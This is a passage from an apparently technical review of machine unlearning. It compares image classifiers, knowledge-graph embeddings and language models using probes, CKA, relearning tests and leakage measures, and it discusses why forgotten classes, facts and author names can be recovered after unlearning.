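The teams used different networks and trained their probes differently, so only comparisons within a column mean much. (Yong and colleagues call their random-label method Amnesiac, after the paper by Graves and colleagues. The settings they list, five passes of further training, fit relabelling rather than the subtraction of recorded updates.)

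In the first two columns, the class was almost as readable after training on random labels as before. Yet Gao and colleagues' random-label networks never classified a forgotten picture correctly.

A probe also recognised 41% to 77% of the class's images in retrained models, which had never been trained on that class, so only the excess over these figures is evidence of memory. For random labels, the excess was 57 percentage points in Lee and colleagues' experiment, 15 in Gao and colleagues' and 30 in Yong and colleagues'.

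Sometimes there is no excess. When Gao and colleagues removed one class of CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on that class was 79.0% after random labelling, compared with 85.2% in retrained models and 75.0% in the original network. These are averages over only five classes, and the results varied widely between them. When the researchers removed more classes at once, accuracy after random labelling exceeded that in retrained models by 11 points for ten classes of CIFAR-100 and by 27 points for 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

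A low probe score on the forgotten class can also come from general damage to the network. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR score close to retraining in Yong and colleagues' column, but the probe's accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to 85% and 24%, respectively. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the probe was still 97% accurate on the other classes after Boundary Shrink, and it could still detect the forgotten class. The same method can evidently leave nearly everything in place or damage much of the network, depending on how the owner applies it.

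A probe also needs many labelled pictures of the forgotten class, which someone who has only the released network may lack. *Source-Free Class Relearning* therefore measures separately what an attacker can recover using only the network and synthetic inputs. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* includes a test that needs only a few real pictures. The test averages their representations and checks whether other pictures of the class lie close to that average.

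### A shortcut through the last layer

When Gao and colleagues trained a network on random labels for airplanes, its accuracy on airplanes dropped to zero within the first few steps, but a probe's accuracy hardly changed from the start of this training to the end. Lee and colleagues compared weights before and after unlearning and found that the change in the last layer dominated for every existing method they tested.

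The geometry of a well-trained classifier explains why such a small change is enough. The representations of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. Suppose the average airplane representation is (1, 0) and the weights for "airplane" are also (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. If training changes those weights to (−0.5, 0) but leaves the representation at (1, 0), the score drops to −0.5, and the classifier picks another class if any scores higher.

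Gao and colleagues prove that, if the representations form such clusters and stay fixed, this reversal is the best solution for a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with rehearsal of the retain set. They suggest that a similar argument holds for random labels. In real networks, they find that the weights for the forgotten class turned away from that class's average representation, while the weights for the other classes barely moved.

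They then trained only the last layer on random labels, which left the network's representation exactly as it was. On CIFAR-10, this network got none of the forgotten class right and 93.4% of the rest, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network.

Gao and colleagues blocked the shortcut by replacing the last layer with the class averages, which they recalculated after every pass. The weights for "airplane" then always match the average airplane, so a method can succeed only by changing the earlier layers. Random labels mostly failed. The network still classified 80.7% of the forgotten class correctly, and a probe recognised 85.7%. UNSIR did much better, with 12.9% for the network and 31.2% for the probe, and the network kept 91.8% accuracy on the other classes.

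Gao and colleagues write that their modified methods consistently score lower on the probe than retraining does. On CIFAR-10, however, random labels and SalUn did not score below the retrained models' 77.4%. UNSIR overshot, scoring 31.2%, far below retraining.

### Planting an error and looking for it afterwards

Four years earlier, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, had already found that changes to the last layer leave much behind. They designed the interclass confusion test, in which confusion is the thing to be forgotten and not the means of forgetting:

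1. Take equal numbers of training pictures from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swap their labels.
2. Train a network on all the data, so that it learns to mix up the two classes.
3. Use an unlearning method to remove the mislabelled pictures.
4. Count how many cats the network still calls dogs, and how many dogs it calls cats.

The count on the mislabelled pictures measures what the network memorised, while the count on new pictures measures how much the false labels affected its general ability to tell cats from dogs.

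Goel and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a 110-layer network and retrained that layer from scratch on the retained data. When they used this method to remove a whole class, the result was indistinguishable from full retraining on every measure they tried. When they used it to remove swapped labels, the network kept confusing cats with dogs, and the errors declined only as they retrained more layers. The same happened with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The false labels had therefore affected the earlier layers, which the class-removal test did not show.

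The planted error is also useful because the network could have learned it only from the mislabelled pictures. A tester who finds it does not need to show that the network differs from a retrained model. Goel and colleagues distrust that comparison, and give the example of an untrained network with random weights, which contains nothing about the forget set but is about as different from a retrained model as a network can be.

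Their test also shows why erasing may not be enough. If half the cat pictures are labelled as dogs and half the dog pictures as cats, the original network can hardly tell the two apart, but a model retrained without the mislabelled pictures can. An unlearning method would have to teach the original network this difference to match the retrained model. Goel and colleagues therefore expect methods that use no retained data, which include several forms of deliberate confusion, to do badly on deletion requests like this.

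The test can assess an unlearning method but not a network that someone else has already trained, because the tester has to plant the error before training. Failing the test shows that removal is incomplete, but, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, passing it does not prove that removal is complete.

### Comparing representations with those of retrained models

A researcher can't compare two networks unit by unit, because networks that start from different random weights may represent the same feature in different units. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for this purpose, avoids the problem by comparing relations between pictures. Both networks receive the same n pictures. Let X and Y be tables with one row for each picture's representation in the first and second network. The calculation has three steps:

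- Multiply every pair of rows to get a table of similarities for each network, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
- Centre each table, so that only differences between pictures count. *RL's Razor* (2025) writes this as K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry.
- Calculate CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ ÷ (‖K̄‖ × ‖L̄‖).

The top of the fraction adds up the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in K̄. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. The result runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the networks arrange the pictures the same way, apart from rotation and overall size.

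Suppose each network represents a picture by one number, and four pictures get the numbers 1, 1, −1 and −1 from the first network and 3, 1, −1 and −3 from the second. For single numbers that average zero, the formula reduces to

CKA = (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)² ÷ (4 × 20) = 0.8

If the second network gave 1, −1, 1 and −1 instead, the products would cancel and CKA would be 0.

Yong and colleagues used CKA to compare seven unlearning methods with ten retrained models. Each method was meant to make ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10. All the networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so even the retrained models had already seen other pictures.

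Besides the three confusion methods, Yong and colleagues tested SCRUB, which trains the network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree on the forget set, and SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest. They also tested two versions of the method from *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which removes one direction from the representation. In the table, "membership" is the percentage score of a membership inference attack on the airplanes.

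| Network | Accuracy: airplanes | Accuracy: other classes | Membership | CKA: airplanes | CKA: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 81.1 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 98.74 | 26.3 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 97.87 | 4.2 | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 84.27 | 22.1 | 0.443 | 0.750 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 27.55 | 20.1 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
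| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.98 | 40.2 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 97.39 | 4.9 | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 98.36 | 10.8 | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 96.90 | 11.0 | 0.630 | 0.891 |

Random labels succeeded by accuracy, but their membership score of 4.2% was well below the retrained model's 26.3%, which risks the Streisand effect. The largest difference was in CKA, where random labels scored 0.087 on airplanes. Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836, so chance differences in training cannot account for such a low score. All the other unlearning methods also fell below that range.

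Yong and colleagues conclude that these networks have forgotten in their outputs without becoming consistent with retraining. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that the networks still retain information about the airplanes. A low CKA score means that a network arranges the pictures differently from a retrained model, for whatever reason. If a lower score meant that more had survived, the random-label network would contain more information about airplanes than the original network, which scored 0.580 and certainly retains what it learned from them.

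For UNSIR, the reason is clearly damage to the network, which now correctly classifies only 27.55% of images from the other classes. Boundary Shrink left the airplanes only partly forgotten and also reduced accuracy on the other classes. Random labels barely reduced accuracy, but Yong and colleagues found that they shifted the network's average representation of airplanes about 1.6 times as far as retraining did, in roughly the same direction.

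*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports much wider disruption in networks made to forget 100 randomly chosen classes. CKA to a retrained model was measured on three other image datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original network averaged 84.6, compared with 5.6 after unlearning with random labels and 8.7 after SalUn. The networks were not meant to forget these images, so the drop is better evidence of collateral damage than of surviving memories.

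With random labels, a probe still identified 74.68% of the airplanes even though the network's CKA on airplanes was almost zero. These results are compatible because the probe and CKA measure different things. Yong and colleagues calculated this CKA from airplanes alone, so it depends on which airplanes the network represents as similar to each other. Centring removes whatever all the airplanes have in common, including whatever sets them apart from birds. (Their printed formula leaves out the centring, but the measure's name implies it.) Random labels could therefore have scrambled the relations among airplanes while leaving most airplanes distinguishable from everything else.

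The high probe score has a second possible explanation. Random labels train the network to treat airplanes as a special group whose members could be anything but airplanes, and a probe might detect that new distinction instead of the old one. Giving retrained models the same random-label training and then probing them would test this. The steady probe accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiment favours the survival of the old distinction over its disappearance and replacement by a new one.

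### Bringing a class back with five pictures

A relearning test addresses the practical question more directly. Yong and colleagues took networks that no longer recognised airplanes, trained them further on five of the forgotten pictures, and counted how many training passes the networks needed to classify 90% of the test airplanes correctly.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
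|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Random labels | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SCRUB's fast recovery is misleading. The network got every picture of the other classes wrong, presumably because it had begun to label everything an airplane, which would take it past the 90% mark without recognising anything. Yong and colleagues therefore judge recovery speed alongside accuracy on the other classes. The retrained models also lost much of that accuracy, so part of their recovery may have the same cause.

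The SSD and POUR-D networks recovered sooner than any retrained model and kept more of their other answers. A network that had lost everything specific to airplanes should have taken about as long to recover as one that never learned them. These results are therefore good evidence that the networks had kept something useful about airplanes, although each method was run only three times.

After unlearning with random labels, the network did not relearn to recognize airplanes. Yong and colleagues do not state how many passes they allowed, but some retrained models took 48, so the limit was presumably at least that. The network's CKA was 0.087, which means it was very different from a retrained model. POUR-D had the highest CKA of all the unlearning methods, yet it relearned airplanes fastest among the methods that could still classify the other classes. In this experiment, resemblance to a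 retrained model did not predict how well a network would resist relearning, and a network that differs from a retrained model does not necessarily still hold the data.

The failure to recover does not prove erasure either. Seven of the ten retrained models learned airplanes from the five pictures, and a network with no trace of the class should do about as well. If the random-label networks had the same three-in-ten chance of failing, all three would fail only about 3% of the time. The sample is too small to be sure, but random labels may have made airplanes harder to learn than they are for a network that has never seen one. Proactive interference can likewise slow people's relearning even when some of the old memory survives.

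The probe result fits this interpretation. With a new last layer trained on thousands of labelled examples, the probe recognised three-quarters of the airplanes. Five pictures and an old last layer that had been trained not to predict "airplane" were a much weaker cue. A stronger test would run longer and include pictures from the other classes, so the network could not succeed by labelling everything an airplane. It would also include retrained models given the same random-label training, to separate the effect of the confusion from that of the original learning.

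Yong and colleagues do not report relearning results for UNSIR or for Boundary Shrink, which had not fully forgotten the airplanes. They repeated the CKA comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with two other kinds of network, and again found representations unlike a retrained model's, but each comparison used only one retrained model.

### Changing the representation directly

If confusion mostly works on the last layer, the obvious remedy is to act on the representation itself. Lee and colleagues' method, ESC, collects the representations of the forgotten pictures and finds the directions in which they are strongest. It then removes the top few directions from every representation before it reaches the last layer:

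new representation = U Uᵀ × old representation

where the columns of U are the directions that remain. No training is necessary. On CIFAR-10 a probe then recognised only 8.5% of the forgotten class, while its accuracy on the other classes stayed at 97.5%. A version that uses a trained mask to remove only parts of each direction scored 29.5% on the forgotten class.

Both scores are below the retrained model's 41.3%. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they reject matching the retrained model as the goal. They want the network to be unable to work out the knowledge from what remains.

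A more serious weakness of ESC is that it does not change the weights of the earlier layers. Anyone with the full network can skip the added step and obtain the original representation, from which a probe can identify 98.4% of the class. The method protects the information only from people who receive just the filtered representation or the network's answers.

POUR-P has the same weakness. It removes a single direction, that of the last layer's weights w for the forgotten class, from each representation z:

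z′ = z − (w·z ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

Le and colleagues prove that this is optimal if each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters are evenly spaced. The remaining classes stay evenly spaced, and the forgotten pictures all move to the centre, where the network does not favour any class.

But a probe can still identify pictures that land at the centre. Suppose three classes remain, 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with the forgotten class in the middle. A probe could score each remaining class by the dot product with its direction and give the forgotten class a constant score of 0.5. A picture from a remaining class scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other two, so its own class has the highest score. A forgotten picture scores 0 for all three, so the constant 0.5 is highest and the probe classifies it correctly too. In practice, Yong and colleagues' probe recognised 83.4% of the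 airplanes after POUR-P, the highest figure for any unlearning method they tested.

POUR-D goes further and trains the earlier layers to produce the filtered representation of the forgotten pictures, so there is no added step to skip. Le and colleagues report that, on a forgotten class of CIFAR-10, its CKA with a retrained model was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for the original network, 0.24 for random labels and 0.28 for Boundary Shrink. Ordinary further training on the other classes reached 0.63, but it requires retained data and POUR-D does not. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 0.57, slightly below the original network's 0.60.

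POUR-D clearly did less damage to the rest of the network than confusion did. Its CKA on the retained classes of CIFAR-10 was 0.94, against 0.84 for random labels without retained data. But a probe in Yong and colleagues' experiment still recognised 70.2% of the airplanes after POUR-D, nearly as many as after random labels, and five pictures were enough to restore the class in two of three runs. On this evidence, POUR-D does not make the forgotten class any harder to recover than confusion does.

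## Whether forgotten facts return when training continues

Yong and colleagues restored the airplane class by training networks on five of the forgotten pictures. Forgotten answers can also return when the new training data contain nothing from the forget set. They can therefore return without an attacker, because owners often keep training released models on new material.

Fazel and colleagues measured whether forgotten facts return when training continues in knowledge graph embeddings, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues did so for language models in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). Both groups also gave a retrained model the same further training. As with savings in people, a model may improve for reasons unrelated to the old memory.

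### Counting only the excess

A retrained model can infer some forgotten facts from others in the graph, and it may infer more of them as it trains further. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract its gain from the unlearned model's:

leakage = (unlearned model's score after further training − its score before) − (retrained model's score after the same training − its score before)

The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the forgotten facts, which is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, averaged over all questions. If the correct answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53.

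Zero leakage means the unlearned model regains the facts no faster than the retrained one. A model that has forgotten little also has little to regain, so leakage is informative only alongside the score at release. One variant with no forgetting step had a leakage of only 0.001, but it had forgotten less than half as much as the retrained model.

### A rival for each forgotten fact

Fazel and colleagues' strongest existing method was GraphDPO, in which Liu and colleagues train an embedding to prefer a substitute to the forgotten answer. This is a form of deliberate confusion. To make the model forget that Bruce Wayne is a friend of James Gordon, the program hides one of the two names, chosen by a coin flip, and picks a random substitute, such as Tony Stark. It avoids anyone directly linked to Gordon in the graph, because the vectors of linked entities tend to be similar and the model could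 hardly tell them apart. The program then minimises

−log σ(β × log(substitute's score ÷ its original score) − β × log(old answer's score ÷ its original score))

where the scores lie between 0 and 1, σ is the same function as in FedLU's loss, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at −log σ(0), or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the substitute's score and halving the old answer's lowers the loss to 0.22. Quadrupling the substitute's score and leaving the old answer's unchanged has exactly the same effect. GraphDPO can therefore satisfy its loss through response competition alone, without weakening the old answer.

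To limit the damage, GraphDPO also retrains on facts about the entity it replaces and keeps the vectors of neighbouring entities close to their original values.

Fazel and colleagues compared it with ZeroFisher, a method by Xiao and colleagues that uses no rival answers and instead estimates how removing the facts should change the vectors. Fazel and colleagues did not test FedLU, whose second step already includes some further training on retained facts, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

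In the main experiment, Fazel and colleagues tried to make the models forget 27,211 facts, 10% of the training facts in FB15k-237. They then trained the models for 20 more passes on a mixture of retained facts and true facts that were new to the models. They tried 48 versions of this further training and, for each forgetting method, report the version that made the forgotten facts return most. They chose these versions using half of a sample of 1,000 forgotten facts and measured the results on the other half.

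With TransE, the original model scored 0.273 on forgotten facts, the retrained model 0.221 and GraphDPO 0.230. An auditor checking at release would have found that GraphDPO had lowered the score by more than four-fifths as much as retraining had. During further training, GraphDPO's score rose by 0.079, while the retrained model's rose by 0.035. The difference between these rises, the leakage, was 0.044, about the same as the 0.043 by which GraphDPO had lowered the original score.

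In one run for which Fazel and colleagues report scores for both models, further training raised GraphDPO from 0.229 to 0.317 and the retrained model from 0.224 to 0.262. GraphDPO's score on retained facts had earlier dropped from 0.280 to 0.263, so further training may have repaired a general ability to infer facts, which the retrained model had never lost. But that repair should bring GraphDPO only to roughly the retrained model's level. Its higher final score is hard to explain unless its vectors still held something specific to the forgotten facts.

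### Why the facts come back

As in the earlier example of McCollum's teammates, forgetting a fact moves vectors that other facts share, and further training moves them back to correct those other facts. Fazel and colleagues checked this by building hybrid models, which took one group of vectors from a model after further training and the rest from the same model at release. Taking the vectors of entities in forgotten facts from the further-trained model reproduced between 95% and 105% of the rise in score. Taking the vectors of relations, such as "plays for", reproduced at most 5.4% in the unlearned models. The small contribution from relations is the more informative finding, because a fact's score depends only on its two entities and its relation.

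Forgotten facts can return even when the further training includes no facts the model already knew. When the model was trained further on only 6,000 new facts, leakage was still 68% of its usual level for GraphDPO and 79% for ZeroFisher.

A linear unit like the one in the two-weight example shows how a model can match a retrained model when it is released and still leak forgotten information. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for both a forgotten input F = (0.8, 0.6) and a retained input R = (1, 0).

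| Stage | Weights | Answer to F | Answer to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on F and R | (1, 0.33) | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained on R alone | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Unlearned by training F towards 0.8 | (0.84, 0.21) | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Unlearned, then trained further on R | (1, 0.21) | 0.93 | 1 |

The retrained unit answers 0.8 to F because F resembles R. After unlearning, the original unit also answers 0.8 to F, but its answer to R has dropped. Training it on R until that answer is correct again reverses 64% of the drop in its answer to F. The same training doesn't change the retrained unit, which already answers R correctly.

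If the unlearning method had instead lowered only the second weight, from 0.33 to 0, the answer to F would again have dropped to 0.8, but the answer to R would have stayed at 1. Further training on R would not have changed the weights, because there would have been no error to correct, and they would already have matched those of the retrained unit.

### Forgetting where later training does not reach

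An entity in a real graph has many neighbours, so a method can rarely find a change that leaves all of them alone. Fazel and colleagues' own method, Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU), predicts how much of each change later training would undo. In their models a fact's score is a distance, and a larger distance means that the model believes the fact less. KAU works as follows:

1. **Set a target.** The program makes 128 false copies of each forgotten fact by replacing one entity at random. It finds the distance that only 5% of these copies fall below, which is typical of a plausible false fact. The target lies part of the way from the forgotten fact's distance to this one. With TransE on FB15k-237, it was 15% of the way.
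2. **Guess the later training.** The program draws some retained facts about the affected entities. It also invents plausible facts to stand in for new ones that might arrive.
3. **Measure the damage.** For each drawn fact, it calculates how far the distance has grown beyond its original value. These increases form a list, r. A distance that has shrunk counts as zero.
4. **Predict the repair.** It calculates how training on the drawn facts would move the vectors: Δ = −(ΦᵀΦ + Σ)⁻¹Φᵀr. Each row of Φ is the gradient of one drawn fact's distance, so multiplying Φ by Φᵀ gives K for every pair of drawn facts. Σ limits the repair, since real training stops before it has corrected everything.
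5. **Change the vectors.** For each forgotten fact, the program takes the distance now and the distance after the predicted repair, and calls the smaller one d. It then reduces the average of max(0, target − d)². A fact therefore counts as forgotten only if it is far enough away both before and after the repair.
6. **Repeat.** The program makes a new draw for every step. Between rounds, it also trains on retained facts and keeps their distances near the original values.

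In a simplified linear version, later training leaves a fraction σ ÷ (λ + σ) of any change, where λ measures how strongly the direction of the change affects the drawn facts and σ takes the place of Σ. If σ is 1, a tenth of the change remains when λ is 9, and all of it remains when λ is 0. KAU favours directions in which more of the change remains.

The table shows leakage on FB15k-237 and CoDEx-L, a larger graph taken from Wikidata. TransH is a variant of TransE that first projects the entities onto a plane specific to the relation.

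| Graph and model | GraphDPO | ZeroFisher | KAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| FB15k-237, TransH | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| CoDEx-L, TransE | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.021 |
| CoDEx-L, TransH | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.031 |
| CoDEx-L, RotatE | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

KAU leaked 46% to 63% less than GraphDPO on FB15k-237 and 50% to 82% less on CoDEx-L. It also preserved retained facts better in every case. The prediction step seems to account for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison with different settings, Fazel and colleagues removed this step while keeping the amount of forgetting about the same, and leakage rose from 0.011 to 0.025. Adding existing defences against relearning to GraphDPO reduced its leakage by at most 11%.

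Even so, KAU does not erase the facts completely. Its leakage still equalled 72% of the difference between the original and retrained models' scores at release with TransH on FB15k-237, and just under 10% with RotatE on CoDEx-L. The leakage on FB15k-237 was at least five times the standard deviation among three retrained models, so chance differences between retrained models do not explain it.

KAU took 13 seconds to make a TransE model forget a tenth of CoDEx-L, compared with 73 seconds for GraphDPO and 240 for retraining. Someone who can retrain in four minutes has little reason to accept any leakage, so KAU would be more useful for models that take much longer to train.

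### Names that return to a language model

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, whose names a model cannot have learned elsewhere. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned the whole collection and made it forget ten of the authors, using gradient ascent, SCRUB and negative preference optimization, which also trains the model away from its old answers.

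They then tested whether the model could again name the forgotten authors from details such as a place and date of birth. One of them is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956. Before the test, the model received one of two kinds of further training:

- **Same authors:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in.
- **Same form:** questions that ask for the full names of authors it had not forgotten, such as one born in Taipei.

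The table gives the percentage of forgotten names that the models produced in full.

| Training steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same form | Retrained model, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The retrained model never produced a forgotten name, so the names that returned must have come from information the unlearned model still held. With only ten authors to forget, each name changes the percentage by about ten points, but that is too little to explain the difference between 0% and 70%.

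Questions about the same authors did no better than the control, even though they contained the names the model had to recall. From this test alone, the names would have looked erased.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model had forgotten. Its old answers all began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning suppressed this opening more than the names that followed. Training on other authors' names restored the opening, and the forgotten names came back with it. In the terms used for single networks, K is larger between questions of the same form. Yoon and colleagues found that such questions had more similar gradients and representations than questions about the same author.

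They tested this explanation by supplying the opening words after gradient ascent. The model then completed about 90% of the forgotten names without further training. These names were still available but had been inaccessible without the opening words, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's students could not recall some words until they saw the category names.

Hu and colleagues had given a different explanation in 2025, concluding that forgotten material returns when the further training is about the same topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that the sets of training text in that comparison differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When they equalised the steps and took the best result from each run, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about him did.

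Filler text cannot reteach the forgotten facts, but this result is weaker evidence that they survived than the result with fictitious names. The score measured how many words an answer shared with the original model's answer, so a model that had only regained its normal way of writing would score higher without recalling any facts.

Another Harry Potter experiment has a similar problem. Yoon and colleagues trained an unlearned model on questions about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is, and its answers about Harry Potter recovered. Some answers scored higher than before unlearning, which suggests that the training had also taught the model how to answer such questions. The experiment had no retrained model for comparison, because that would have required training Llama 2 again without any text about Harry Potter.

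Training on some of the forgotten facts can also bring back others. Hinton and Plaut reported this effect for random patterns. Nearly four decades later, Deeb and Roger found it in language models, in a 2024 experiment that Fazel and colleagues cite.

### Replacement answers

Gradient ascent and the two other methods that Yoon and colleagues used push a model away from its old answer without teaching it a new one. Other methods teach a replacement, usually a refusal. One trains the model to reply that it does not know. Another uses direct preference optimization, which GraphDPO adapts for graphs, to make the model prefer a refusal to the old answer.

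Yoon and colleagues tested both on the fictitious authors. The models stopped giving the names sooner than with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization. But after further training on other authors' names, they recovered nearly all the forgotten ones within a few steps. Models that had unlearned without replacement answers also recovered names, but consistently fewer.

Response competition would predict this. The refusal blocks the name without removing it, so the model can produce the name again if anything weakens the refusal. A refusal is also unusually easy to weaken for a competing response, because it is the same for every question. Training the model to answer any question of that form teaches it not to refuse questions about the forgotten authors either.

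A different false name for each author might last longer, since learning the name of an author from Taipei would not train the model to drop the false name for the one from Kuwait City. Yoon and colleagues did not test this. GraphDPO uses a separate substitute for each fact, and its facts still returned. However, they returned because of shared entity vectors, and language models do not store facts in that way.

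### Varied questions

If a model forgets the form of an answer instead of its content, the owner can vary the form. Yoon and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each question about a forgotten author in a different style. One version mentions someone born in Kuwait City who later became a known author, and asks who it was. They measured the similarity of two questions as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

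Rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forgotten questions and the same-form questions from 0.45 to 0.22.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, no forgotten name returned during further training. Supplying the opening words recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none at the later checkpoints. Paraphrases from a smaller open model, Llama 3 8B, gave nearly the same protection.

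However, the test of further training was less strict than it looks because it used the original form of question, which the rewritten questions no longer resembled. A stricter test would train the model on equally varied questions about other authors. The test with the opening words does not have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the names were gone.

The model also forgot much that it should have kept. The overlap between its answers about the other 190 authors and the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions and 0.41 with the rewritten ones. The rewritten questions did less damage, but part of the apparent forgetting may still be because the model answers badly in general.

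### Distant weights and fresh networks

Two other remedies act on the weights. *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), by Siddiqui and colleagues, proposes the first, which is to push the weights away from their original values during unlearning. According to Fazel and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues found that training on retained pictures alone restored forgotten ones in most unlearned image classifiers, but not in a retrained model. The methods that best resisted this recovery also had the lowest test accuracy.

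Fazel and colleagues tested the idea on TransE by rewarding the program for moving the edited vectors further from where they started. At a similar level of forgetting, leakage fell from 0.025 to 0.017, compared with 0.011 for KAU. A related method, which adds random noise to the vectors and then trains on retained facts, increased leakage to 0.031.

Moving the weights further helps only if they move in a direction that later training doesn't undo. In the example with F and R, pushing the weights further along F would make the unit forget more, but training on R would still undo 64% of the change. Lowering only the second weight moves the weights further than the first method did (0.33 instead of 0.2), and training on R undoes none of that change.

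The second remedy replaces the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first make a model stop showing the unwanted knowledge, then train a new network with random starting weights to imitate its outputs. The new network relearned the removed knowledge much less easily than the old one. The new network learns only from the first model's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that survives in that model's weights but never affects its outputs. This method would also remove the hidden copy in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof.

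Training a model to imitate another's outputs does not prevent fast relearning if the old weights stay in place. According to Fazel and colleagues, Lee and Foote also found that a model trained to match a retrained model's outputs still relearned faster than the retrained model did. This is direct evidence that a model can stop showing what it learned in its outputs and still retain something that speeds up relearning.

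Retraining a network from scratch uses the computation that unlearning is meant to save. Lee, Foote and colleagues propose a compromise, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model by mixing random noise into its weights and then repairs it by distillation. They set the amount of noise, α, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that relearning became consistently harder as they raised it from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Resistance rose roughly in proportion to the damage when the model had to forget a language, but most of the gain came at lower levels of damage when it had to forget arithmetic. These experiments tested broad abilities rather than individual facts or training samples. UNDO still needs a large fraction of the computation for full retraining.
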